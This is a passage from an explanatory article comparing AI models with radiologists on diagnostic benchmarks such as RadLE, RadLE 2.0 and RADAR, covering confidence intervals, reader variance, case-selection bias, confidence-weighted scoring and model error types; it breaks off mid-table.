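Experts can also be a low standard of comparison when the questions are hard for them. In August 2025, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported that the best model they tested was on par with expert radiologists on RSNA's "Case of the Day" quiz (Morton, in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*). According to Datta and colleagues, that model, OpenAI's o1, scored 59%, so the experts can't have scored far above that.

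### How test conditions differ from practice

Radiologists and models both take RadLE under conditions that differ from clinical practice, and some of these differences help one group more than the other.

| Test condition | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Someone has already picked the image | Helps both, and probably models more, because they are poor at searching whole scans |
| No clinical history | Hurts both, and probably models more, because they lean heavily on text |
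| No earlier scans | Hurts radiologists, who normally compare |
| No colleague, textbook or further scan | Hurts radiologists, while a model still has what it learned from textbooks |
| No queue of other patients | Helps radiologists |
| Every case has a notable diagnosis | Helps readers who know this from board exams and look for something rare |

These effects don't cancel out predictably. Under such conditions, a radiologist could score well below their usual performance at work, where a doubtful spot leads to a phone call or a second scan. They could also score higher because they aren't interrupted during a test.

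Giving radiologists and models the same images at least shows whether the task is possible. *CardioLens* (2026), a benchmark for heart MRI, did this with 98 cases, each showing either a normal heart or one of two groups of heart disease. An independent radiologist received the same 32 selected images per case as the models and classified 96 of the 98 cases correctly. The selected images therefore contained enough evidence to make the diagnosis, so missing slices don't explain the models' failures. But the test had only one reader and three possible answers, so the 98% accuracy is weak evidence of how well radiologists perform in general or at open diagnosis.

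Practice with the exam format also matters. In a *BMJ* study, 26 radiologists outperformed a commercial AI tool on 300 radiographs in the style of the British rapid-reporting exam. All of them had passed the exam the year before, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* (2022), so they were probably better at this task than many senior colleagues who last took an exam twenty years ago.

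### How often radiologists err and disagree

On the children's fractures, the radiologists missed about 25% of the injuries and raised a false alarm in about 9% of the children without one. On chest X-rays, agreement in the study by Wei and colleagues ranged from good for hiatal hernia to mediocre for airspace opacity. Disagreement is also common in breast imaging, where radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram is on a standard scale called BI-RADS. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) compares six radiologists at three levels of experience:

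| Experience | Agreement within the group (kappa) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 0.25 | below 52.9% |
| 6–10 years | 0.65 | 46.1% |
| More than 10 years | 0.76 | 51.1% |
| AI alone | – | 52.9% |

Macro-F1 scores each category on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The developers conclude that their AI matches senior radiologists. That may be true, but the comparison relies on very few senior radiologists, because the study split six radiologists into three groups. The senior readers also agreed with each other fairly well, although their macro-F1 was only 51%. The two measures use different scales, but agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that they are right.

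Some studies rely on a single radiologist. In *AI calls the bluff*, one radiologist tried to distinguish benign breast lesions from an aggressive type of cancer and was right in 65% of cases. Another radiologist might have scored 55% or 80%, but the study didn't test any others.

Because of spectrum bias, none of these percentages measures the error rate in everyday work. The fracture study's published figures imply that nearly three-quarters of its images showed the injury, a far higher share than a hospital would see.

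### Confidence on hard X-rays

RadLE 2.0 scores radiologists on confidence as well as accuracy, so the human standard now includes calibration. *Improving the Relationship Between Confidence and Competence*, a review of the psychology and medical literature, notes that radiology training emphasizes confidence less than competence.

A study published in *Radiology* in 2026 shows how far clinicians' confidence can differ from their accuracy. Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and the Rambam hospital led it with Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the participants were 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians. They decided whether bone X-rays showed a tumour or were normal, starting with three practice images, followed by 48 hospital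 images of varying difficulty. The analysis covers 2,806 decisions, an average of 36 per person.

On the hardest images, the participants were right about 37% of the time, but their average confidence was still about 80%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so something in the images must have misled them, such as a tumour that resembles healthy bone.

The 37% accuracy on hard cases pools all the participants, almost two-thirds of whom were not radiologists, so it would be wrong to quote it as radiologists' accuracy. If the researchers identified hard images by how many participants got them wrong, accuracy on those images is also low partly by definition. That would not explain the participants' high confidence, which is the more worrying result. Bercovich told ynet that the study points to a human limitation in decision-making and not to a lack of professionalism.

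Under RadLE 2.0's rules, a reader who claims top confidence in a diagnosis with a 37% chance of being right loses an average of 2.6 points.

Results from such experiments may not generalise to clinical work. *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* acknowledges a large literature on overconfident physicians, but warns that many of the tests resemble real work too little. In practice, a radiologist who is unsure about a bone can order an MRI instead of choosing between "tumour" and "normal". The paper also separates a general tendency towards high or low confidence from the ability to tell one's own right and wrong decisions apart, much like the distinction between calibration and discrimination for models. The radiologist in *AI calls the bluff* wasn't very good at telling right decisions from wrong ones, with average confidence ratings of 3.14 and 3.59 for the two kinds of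 correct answer and 2.92 and 3.27 for the two kinds of error.

### How precise a benchmark score is

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a score could change with a different sample of cases. Researchers calculate it with a method that captures the true score in about 95% of samples. For a score *p* on *n* cases, it extends roughly this far in each direction:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

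| Cases | Interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 (first RadLE) | 36% to 64% |
| 200 (RadLE 2.0) | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

The margin is about 14 points with 50 cases and 7 with 200, because halving it takes four times as many cases. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all 50 cases right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Datta and colleagues used, corrects for this and runs from 93% to 100% in this example.

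Comparing two models on the same cases requires a different calculation. Suppose model A gets 30 of 50 right and model B gets 25. The 10-point lead depends only on the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If A alone was right on 8 and B alone on 3, 11 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 23% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

### Readers are a sample too

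Four other radiologists would have scored differently from the four in the first RadLE, even on the same 50 cases. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis takes both kinds of chance into account. In the usual design, every reader reads every case, and the uncertainty of the panel's average then has three parts:

variance of the average = *V*(readers) / *R* + *V*(cases) / *C* + *V*(rest) / (*R* × *C*)

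*R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. The first variance reflects differences in skill between readers, and the second reflects differences in difficulty between cases. The third covers everything else, such as a reader knowing one rare disease well. More cases shrink the second and third parts but not the first, because a panel of four is still a small sample of readers however many cases they read.

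*AI assisted x ray radiomics boosts bone tumour classification* describes a study of this type, in which seven radiologists read radiographs from 168 patients with knee tumours, then read them again with AI help after a four-week break. The next table compares panels of different sizes, on the assumption that individual radiologists' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, about the same as in the fracture study. It includes only the uncertainty from the choice of readers.

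| Readers | Margin for the average radiologist |
|---|---|
| 4 (first RadLE) | ±16 points |
| 7 (knee tumour study) | ±9 points |
| 26 (British exam study) | ±4 points |

The margin for four readers is so wide partly because four people are also too few to show how much radiologists differ.

Researchers can unintentionally understate the margin of error by pooling radiologists' votes. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) distinguishes pooled results, which count every radiologist's vote, from majority results, which count one decision per case. If four radiologists read 50 cases, pooling yields 200 votes, and treating them as independent gives a margin of 7 points instead of 14. But the votes aren't independent, because a difficult case can mislead all four radiologists, and one radiologist's weakness will affect their votes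 on many cases.

In the first RadLE, Datta and colleagues averaged the scores within each group before comparing the groups. The published interval for the trainees, 39% to 52%, therefore does not account for how much other trainees might differ from these four. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that groups of four are too small to show much about how readers vary.

A panel of four can still support a conclusion when the gap is big enough. If the choice of readers adds 16 points of uncertainty and the choice of cases adds 14, the combined margin is about 21 points (√(16² + 14²)). The radiologists' lead over GPT-5 was more than twice that margin. Gemini 3.0 Pro led the trainees by only 6 points, which couldn't have shown that the model was better than trainees in general, even if the 45% figure was correct.

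### When radiologists choose the cases and the answers

Radiologists can have a large advantage when other radiologists select the cases, and larger panels don't remove it. Suppose radiologists and a model are equally good overall but have different strengths, and contributors submit 200 cases. Two reviewers, who are as good as the other radiologists, keep only the cases that both can diagnose.

| Cases | Number submitted | Radiologists' accuracy | Model's accuracy | Number selected |
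|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier for radiologists | 100 | 90% | 50% | 81 |
| Easier for the model | 100 | 50% | 90% | 25 |
| All submitted | 200 | 70% | 70% | – |
| All selected | 106 | 81% | 59% | 106 |

The selection alone turns a tie into a lead of about 21 points. Its effect on RadLE was probably smaller, because the reviewers judged whether an image was sufficient for the diagnosis and didn't have to solve each case blind. The selection is very unlikely to explain the whole gap in 2025. But as models get closer to radiologists, a bias of even 5 or 10 points could determine which group appears to be ahead.

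When the answer key comes from expert opinion, a model also loses points for correctly identifying something the experts missed. This could happen often on misleading images. If three clinicians each had a 37% chance of being right about a misleading bone X-ray and voted independently, the majority would be right only 31% of the time (0.37³ + 3 × 0.37² × 0.63). A radiologist who made the same mistake as the majority would then usually gain points, and the scores could not show that a model was better than the experts who wrote the key.

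The same people often grade the answers too. For ClinEdge, the set of difficult, mostly orthopaedic cases, Sharma and colleagues had a panel of 19 experienced physicians check every case before inclusion and later review every grade. The panel settled disagreements by discussion and majority view. This process catches careless mistakes by individuals but not a mistaken belief that most of the panel shares, because the panel would apply that belief both when approving the case and when grading the answer.

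Giving the roles to different people removes some of the circularity. The *CardioLens* reader had no part in the original reports, and Datta and colleagues had experts score the answers without knowing their source. Blind scoring prevents favouritism but doesn't affect which cases are in the test.

A better safeguard is to base the answers on evidence that the readers don't have. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* reanalyses a study in which 13 radiologists and chiropractors judged 300 X-rays of the lower spine. Fifty of the X-rays showed a serious abnormality, such as a tumour or an infection. Other imaging, including MRI and CT, had confirmed these abnormalities, so the readers' opinions didn't influence the answers for those cases. But the researchers had found the 50 cases through the original radiology reports, so an abnormality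 that the first radiologist overlooked was unlikely to be included.

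## How large the gap to radiologists is and how it has moved

In September 2025, radiologists scored nearly three times as high as the best model on the first RadLE.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Points out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists (average) | 83% | 41.5 |
| Four trainees (average) | 45% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 14.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 11.5 |
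| Grok-4 | 12% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0.5 |

GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by half a point, which is too small a difference to rank them. Radiologists lead both models by about 26 points out of 50, far more than chance variation in the choice of cases or readers could produce.

### Two figures that can't be right

Two numbers in the RadLE paper are impossible as printed, and one of them affects the later claim that a model had overtaken trainees.

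The first is the trainees' 45%, which is lower than their accuracy on any single type of scan. Weighted by the numbers of CT scans, MRI scans and radiographs, the paper's own breakdown gives:

(24 × 57% + 13 × 58% + 13 × 53%) / 50 = 56.2%

That is about 28 points, not 22.5. The trainees' published confidence interval, 39% to 52%, fits a score of 45%, so the mistake may well be in the breakdown. Only the lab has the answers, though. Datta and colleagues repeated the 45% figure two months later without mentioning the discrepancy.

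The other number comes from a Friedman test, which checks whether several groups that took the same cases really differ. For each case, the test ranks the seven groups (radiologists, trainees and five models) from 1 to 7. It then adds up each group's ranks and compares the totals. The statistic is 0 if all the totals are equal. It is highest if every case produces the same ranking, so that the totals are 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 350:

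maximum = number of cases × (number of groups − 1) = 50 × 6 = 300

The paper reports a value of 336. Ranking all 13 test-takers separately could produce that value, since the maximum would then be 600, but the paper describes a different test. The error matters little, because the test only checks whether all seven groups perform alike, and the difference between 83% and 1% is clear without it.

### Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025

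Two months after the first results, the lab tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases, with the same prompt and grading rules. The model scored 51% through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three API runs. For models used through web interfaces, the gap between the best model and the radiologists fell from 53 percentage points to 32. Through the API, where GPT-5 had reached at most 26%, the gap fell from 57 points to 26.

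Gemini also outscored the trainees if they scored 45%. If they scored 56%, Gemini was 5 points behind them through its web interface and about level with them through the API.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a case of acute appendicitis. GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix. In its written reasoning, it moved between two forms of intussusception (one piece of bowel sliding into the next), switched to Crohn's disease, and finally settled, wrongly, on intussusception. Gemini located the appendix, described it as swollen with inflamed fat around it, ruled out five similar-looking conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. The lab chose this one case to show progress, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The case does show that GPT-5's failures on RadLE weren't limited to rare diseases, because appendicitis is among the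 most common abdominal emergencies.

Google's systems had already received all 50 test images when the lab tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the lab never sent the diagnoses. Even if Google had kept the images against the lab's settings, they would have been of little use for training. Grading is a more realistic concern, because it is harder to hide a model's identity from the graders when they have only one new model to grade, and half points leave room for judgment. Generous half points might add a few percentage points to Gemini's score, but are very unlikely to add 20.

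### RadLE 2.0 in July 2026

The second version of RadLE tested sixteen models. According to The Decoder, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on the main, confidence-weighted index, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. An earlier Claude model had come last on the first version ten months before.

The radiologists' score of 988.7 is about half the maximum, but they may have got well over half the cases right. A right answer earns at most 10 points, so they must have averaged at least 99 right answers, though they could have had many more and lost points on errors. If they had answered every case at top confidence, they would have needed about 149 right and 51 wrong, an accuracy of 75%. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5 had at least 76 right answers, and would have needed 138 if it had answered every case at top confidence.

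Claude Fable 5 would have closed the gap of about 231 points by turning 12 of its most confident errors into confident right answers, which gains 20 points each. It could also have closed the gap without any more knowledge, by answering "I don't know" instead of making 23 such errors, if it made that many. According to The Decoder, the research team thinks several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

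#### Why three models came first

Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the main index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over to a human radiologist. Gemini's accuracy was close to the radiologists', but it scored lower than Claude on the main index, so it must have lost points by giving high confidence to wrong answers or failed to earn them by giving low confidence to right ones.

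The index for handover can also separate models that the main index treats as equal. In this invented example, both models use only top confidence or "I don't know":

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 60 | 120 |
| Confidence-weighted score | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy across all cases | 50% | 35% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 71% | 88% |
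| Coverage | 70% | 40% |

Model X saves the radiologist more work, but Model Y makes fewer mistakes that someone has to catch. Which is readier for handover depends on how the index weights reliability against coverage.

Muse Spark's first place is consistent with its behaviour elsewhere. The Decoder writes that Meta had recently cut the model's rate of made-up answers nearly in half, mainly because it now declines more questions. Grok 4.5, by contrast, has more knowledge than its predecessor but is also more confident in its wrong answers.

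Open models and models trained for medicine were far behind. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium to high confidence, which this scoring penalizes heavily. A model that answered all 200 cases at the middle confidence level and got 30% right would score −400, while a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.

#### Near-equal accuracy

Gemini 3 Pro was 26 to 32 percentage points less accurate than the radiologists on the first version of RadLE, but almost level with them on the second. The model hadn't become better at radiology in between, so the gap must have narrowed mostly because of differences between the two versions.

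The 200 cases may suit models better, or radiologists worse, than the first 50 did, and the panel of radiologists may have been weaker. But the new rules alone could account for part of the change. A radiologist who says "I don't know" gives up the chance of a correct guess, while a model that always answers will guess some cases correctly. Suppose a radiologist gets 130 cases right and 31 wrong and abstains on 39, while a model gets 130 right and 70 wrong, with every answer given at top confidence. Both have an accuracy of 65%, but the radiologist scores 990 points and the model 600.

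The two versions therefore don't form a single trend line. The November 2025 result shows clear progress on a fixed set of cases. RadLE 2.0 shows that the best models of mid-2026 still made more serious errors than radiologists, but it can't show how much of the remaining gap on the first version had closed. Major companies have released newer models since July, so the present gap may be smaller than 231 points. The lab plans to add new models as they appear and has announced a full paper.

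### One model on five tests

On other tests, models score much closer to radiologists, or above them. This is partly because the tests evaluated different models, but o3's scores also vary widely across the several tests that included it.

| Test | What o3 received | o3's score |
|---|---|---|
| First RadLE | Image and an open question | 23% |
| RadM-Bench, hospital cases | History, chosen slices and an open question | 0.79 out of 3 (26%) |
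| RadM-Bench, teaching cases | History, chosen slices and an open question | 1.14 out of 3 (38%) |
| Japanese radiology board exam, images removed | Exam questions | 67% |
| Japanese radiology board exam | Exam questions with images | 72% |
| Exam for radiologic technologists | Exam questions, most of them without images | 90% |

o3 scored 90% on one radiology exam and failed three-quarters of another. RadM-Bench percentages are shares of the maximum score, not of cases diagnosed correctly, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

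The 90% is o3's score on a 200-question exam for technologists, the people who operate the scanners, as reported in AuntMinnie's *LLMs fit for writing mock rad tech exams*. Only 27 of the questions required interpreting an image. o3 scored 92% on the other 173, which implies that it got about 21 of the 27 image questions right. The researchers still considered all the models weak on image questions, and 27 questions for technologists provide very little evidence about diagnosis.

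The Japanese exam certifies radiologists, so its questions are closer to the task. Morton's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models, and that the University of Tokyo researchers saw a substantial improvement since their previous test in June 2024. Human raters also gave the two models' responses good marks for legitimacy. The improvement is real, but only 5 of o3's 72 percentage points depended on the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% on RadLE, which gave models no text except the same prompt for every case.

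Models also scored low on RadM-Bench's ordinary hospital cases, which are less difficult than RadLE's, even with a history and five attempts. On these cases, o3 averaged less than 1 point out of 3, the score for ranking the right general type of disease first, and the open model InternVL3-78B scored 0.75. All ten models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged below 1.5 on both halves of the benchmark.

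Difficult cases therefore can't be the whole explanation. Models of that generation were poor at open diagnosis even in routine patients, which the board exams didn't reveal because they supplied text and answer options. But RadM-Bench doesn't measure a gap to radiologists, because Wu and colleagues graded the models on a scale and didn't compare them with a panel of readers. Some radiologists would lose points too, since the benchmark requires both location and cause.

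### Tests where radiologists score lower

A gap can also be small because the human score is low. On RSNA's "Case of the Day" quiz, OpenAI's o1 matched the experts with a score of 59%. Its successor, o3, scored 60 points below the radiologists on RadLE.

The Japanese results suggest that the quiz's exam format makes it easier for models. Radiologists seem to have found the quiz much harder than RadLE, whose selection of cases somewhat favoured them. An unbiased set of hard cases might well produce a gap between 0 and 53 points, and neither figure should count as the general gap between AI and experts in 2025.

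MedGemma also beat all three human readers on ReXVQA, but the readers were residents, so the result doesn't show that it outperforms specialists. The questions are multiple-choice and can often be answered without the image, and the images are ordinary chest X-rays, the most common kind in medical models' training data.

The order is reversed on RadLE 2.0, where large general-purpose models rank highest and medical models rank near the bottom. Training on many thousands of chest X-rays helps a model recognise fluid around a lung. It helps much less with an unusual bone disease on MRI, where the largest general-purpose models probably have more textbook knowledge. It also doesn't train a small model to indicate when it can't make a diagnosis.

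### Harrison.Rad and the British specialist exam

The benefit of medical training is clearer in the tests Harrison.ai ran to evaluate its own model. Mall and colleagues simulated both formats of the British exam, using X-rays from outside the training data. The old format has 30 radiographs per sheet, and candidates need at least 27 right to pass. The current format has 25 abnormal cases per sheet, each worth up to five marks. In the simulation, a language model marked these answers. The researchers also pooled 13,390 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis from several sets of X-rays.

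| Model | Old format, sheets passed | Current format, sheets passed | Current format, median marks out of 125 | Multiple-choice diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 15.7% | 62.5% | 86.5 | 78.0% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 24.3% | 50% | 73.5 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 44.0 | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 38.0 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 23.0 | 59.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0% | 0% | 18.0 | 79.3% |

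The plus sign stands for a version that can consult the company's other models.

GPT-5.4 is only about 4 percentage points behind Harrison.Rad 1.5 on multiple-choice questions, yet it didn't pass a single sheet of either exam. MedGemma is even closer when given answer options but scores far lower without them. A company could therefore make general-purpose models appear to have caught up by publishing only the last column, or appear not to have by publishing only the two columns of pass rates.

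The old format exaggerates differences because each 30-radiograph sheet is scored only as a pass or a fail. On a separate set of questions, GPT-5.4 told normal from abnormal X-rays 70.6% of the time. At that rate it would get about 21 of 30 radiographs right even if it never named the wrong disease, so it would almost never reach the 27 needed to pass. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was right 82.8% of the time, which is high enough to pass a sheet occasionally by luck.

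Its 24.3% is still poor by human standards, since 40 to 59% of candidates pass this part of the exam at the first attempt. The 85.67% that the company had reported for its earlier model is also less impressive than it sounds, because it equals 51.4 out of 60 points and the pass mark is 54.

In the current format, Harrison.ai's models reached the pass mark on at least half of the 16 sheets. The company estimated this mark for each sheet with the Angoff method, in which judges predict how a barely competent candidate would do. The pass marks averaged 73.2 out of 125. The company's radiologists checked these pass marks and would have set them lower, at around half the available marks, but GPT-5.4's median score of 44 would still have failed.

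Mall and colleagues' comparison was unfair to the general-purpose models. They ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and cut Claude's answers off at 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, while allowing Harrison.Rad 300 tokens and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 512. The exam awards up to five marks for a full description, so the limit may have lowered Claude's score considerably, and its last place among the three general-purpose models is not good evidence that it is the weakest. Switching off reasoning may have hurt GPT-5.4 less, since extra reasoning hardly improved GPT-5's results on RadLE.

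Outside evaluators have also tested the earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1. In a 2025 challenge by the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 judgments about reports on 117 cases. They found the model's reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time and radiologists' reports 79.6% of the time. This 14-point gap is far smaller than RadLE's, but the task was more routine, covered only the kind of X-ray the model was built for, and required an acceptable report rather than one exact diagnosis.

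In another outside study, radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared reports from several models. Each chose Harrison.Rad 1 most often (39.2% to 66.5% of the time) and Gemini 2.5 least often (5.7% to 9.4%). Harrison.Rad also invented findings less often than Gemini (5.7% against 10.8%). These studies make it much less likely that the company's own results are just a product of its test conditions, but they don't compare Harrison.Rad with the general-purpose models of 2026.

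### RADAR and abdominal CT

The strongest claim of expert performance concerns abdominal CT, which is much harder to interpret than plain X-rays. In September 2026, *Science* published *RADAR*, a paper about a model developed by Alibaba's research institute DAMO Academy and a university hospital in Hangzhou. The model was trained on more than 400,000 CT examinations and radiologists' reports on them. It checks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body.

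Earlier attempts had trouble because a small abnormality gets lost among hundreds of slices of normal tissue. RADAR divides the abdomen into organs and matches each organ with the sentences about it in the report. To check a new scan, it calculates whether the organ better fits a description of the finding or a description of its absence. It doesn't write an answer, so it can't produce a plausible but false report, but it also can't name anything outside its list of findings.

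澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, describes a comparison of RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 of them senior and 15 junior, on CT scans from 300 patients. On average, RADAR did better than all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the senior ones. The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than RADAR.

That is a larger and more varied panel than either group in the first RadLE, and the model also performed well on other data. On 39,160 examinations from routine practice, its average AUC for telling patients with a finding from those without it was 0.913. 新智元's *Hinton错了!中国AI登顶Science,全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), another Chinese report, gives an average of about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans. For four types of cancer with pathology as the reference standard, the AUC ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.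 This last result matters because copying radiologists' reporting habits could not have produced it.

Specialised CT models had been clearly worse than radiologists not long before. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) compared a model that also learned from scans and reports with three board-certified radiologists on 100 patients. The radiologists were noticeably better overall, and the model matched them only on some conditions, such as cirrhosis and an enlarged spleen. The two studies used different patients and readers, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress, but models improved relative to radiologists, as they did on RadLE.

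RADAR and RadLE test different skills, so they don't contradict each other. RADAR answers a separate yes-or-no question for each finding on its list. A radiologist who sees a lump in the liver also has to decide what it is, because liver cancer needs treatment and a haemangioma, a harmless knot of blood vessels, usually doesn't.

Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, tested RADAR on this task with scans from 517 patients, each of whom had a haemangioma, one of two cancers that start in the liver, or a cancer that had spread there. RADAR's highest-scoring diagnosis of the four was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 42% for always answering "spread from elsewhere". It misclassified 129 of the 421 malignant tumours as benign haemangiomas and identified only 22% of the cancers that start in the liver's bile ducts.

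The study included no radiologists, so it doesn't show how far RADAR is from them. Much of the weakness comes from how RADAR produces its scores. It was trained to predict whether each finding is present, not which of four is most likely. If its scores for haemangioma tend to be high, haemangioma will get the highest score too often, even when the model has detected signs of cancer.

Yamagishi and colleagues checked this by leaving RADAR unchanged and training a simple classifier on the numbers it uses internally to represent the liver. On the same scans, accuracy rose by 21.7 percentage points to about 76%. Radiologists usually scan the liver several times as contrast dye passes through it. With all four of these phases, the classifier reached 79.9% accuracy and mistook only 5 of the 421 malignant tumours for haemangiomas. RADAR's internal numbers therefore contained most of the relevant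 differences between tumours, but its standard output didn't reflect them.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to another hospital, where only one phase was available. Among 82 patients there, RADAR's standard output was right 72.0% of the time and the new classifier 65.9%. The classifier was safer despite its lower accuracy, because it labelled none of the 47 malignant tumours as harmless, while the standard output labelled 8 of them that way. However, the classifier labelled 14 of the 35 benign haemangiomas as cancer. After Yamagishi and colleagues adjusted it to the new hospital's cases, its accuracy rose to 76.8%, but it then labelled 6 of the malignant tumours as harmless.

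## What the models get wrong

A model that misdiagnoses the smoker's CT may have missed the tumour, detected it but mistaken it for a scar, or never learned what this kind of cancer looks like. Developers need to know which, because a better vision encoder would help most with missed tumours, and more medical training text would help most with gaps in knowledge.

### The RadLE error taxonomy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Datta and colleagues read these reasoning traces for the first RadLE and sorted the errors into six types. Their examples all come from GPT-5.

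| Type of error | Case | What GPT-5 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Ureterocele: the lower end of the ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder, balloons into the bladder | Nothing about the ballooning, which radiologists could see clearly |
| Over-detection | The same case | Many cysts in both kidneys, which looked normal, and a diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalisation | Hydatid cyst, caused by a tapeworm, in the right atrium of the heart | A cyst in the middle of the chest, with no mention of the atrium |
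| Misattribution | Dislocation of the joint between collarbone and shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, which was correct, but then a diagnosis of a dislocated shoulder |
| Premature closure | Joubert syndrome, an inherited malformation of the brain | An abnormal pons (part of the brainstem), a diagnosis of central pontine myelinolysis, and "no further explanations needed" |
| Findings that contradict the conclusion | Abnormal chest X-ray | A narrow heart and overinflated lungs, then the conclusion that the X-ray was normal |

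Datta and colleagues classify under-detection, over-detection and mislocalisation as errors of perception, and misattribution and premature closure as errors of interpretation. Their taxonomy has no category for missing knowledge. A model that had never learned about Joubert syndrome would have to give some other diagnosis, and its trace could easily look like premature closure.

The taxonomy also includes four biases known from psychology. One is availability bias, a tendency to choose familiar diagnoses. GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or pulmonary embolism when the patient had a rarer chest condition, such as scimitar syndrome. Datta and colleagues suspect this happens because public datasets contain too many cases of the common diseases, but they didn't test this. Another is inattentional bias. In a patient with high blood pressure in the vein that feeds the liver, GPT-5 focused on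 an artefact in the spleen and missed the shrunken liver and the swollen veins of the oesophagus. This is hard to distinguish from under-detection.

Radiologists and cognitive psychologists developed the taxonomy in repeated review sessions, starting from existing classifications of human radiologists' errors. They dropped the types that can't occur with a single image and no history. The paper doesn't report how often each type occurred, or how often two raters chose the same type for the same error, but its discussion refers to "the prevalence of perceptual errors, particularly under-detection". That may well be right, but the evidence has to come from other studies. The lab has announced another error taxonomy for its full paper on RadLE 2.0, according to The Decoder.

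### Supplying the missing findings

*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 720 Eurorad cases, each with a patient history, about eight images on average and five possible diagnoses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2%. Two medical experts checked 202 steps of written reasoning from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of the steps. They attributed 34 of these errors to misread images and 10 to faulty reasoning. GPT-5 classified the errors in a sample of 1,509 faulty steps, where one step could contain several kinds. It found image errors in 64% of the steps, reasoning errors in 39% and errors of medical knowledge in 24%.

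The share of image errors is probably higher here than in ordinary use, because Yao and colleagues removed many cases that language models could solve from the text. Their stronger evidence comes from giving the models a radiologist's written summary of the findings. GPT-5's accuracy rose 42 percentage points, from about 46% to 88%, and three weaker models gained about as much or more. When GPT-5 first had to write its own description of the images, its accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points.

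GPT-5 could pick the right diagnosis in most cases once someone had described the findings in words. But the radiologists who wrote the summaries knew the diagnosis and probably chose details that pointed to it, so they had done some of the interpretation as well as identifying the findings.

In *ABRA*, Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment without preselected slices. Ten models operated a real image viewer, where they could scroll through a scan, change the window and draw outlines. In one task, they had to outline an abnormality on a chest CT, such as a lung nodule. In an easier version, a simulated detection tool supplied the finding. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model's outline overlaps with one based on radiologists' outlines.

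| Model | With the finding supplied | From the images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The models used the viewer's controls well in both versions, so trouble with the software doesn't explain the drop in scores. The high scores show little about diagnosis, because a model that is given the location only has to copy it. The low scores may understate the models' ability to recognise nodules, because nodules are small and a model that recognises one but draws its outline a centimetre away can score zero. Still, a score of 0.02 is very poor for a task that radiologists do routinely.

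### DrVD-Bench

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on DrVD-Bench, the benchmark that goes step by step from the type of scan to the diagnosis. Its 7,789 image-question pairs also cover ultrasound and microscope images. In the main part, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 86% of the questions about basic information, 66% of those about anatomy, 41% of those about lesions and 48% of those about diagnosis.

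Twelve of the 19 models were better at diagnosis than at lesions. Zhou and colleagues call this "overdiagnosis without understanding". But the main part used different questions for each step, and the diagnosis questions may simply have been easier. Another part of the benchmark allows a fairer comparison, because the questions for every step concern the same 487 images. These are the results when the models answered each question separately:

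| Model | Type of scan | Body part | Organ | Lesion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
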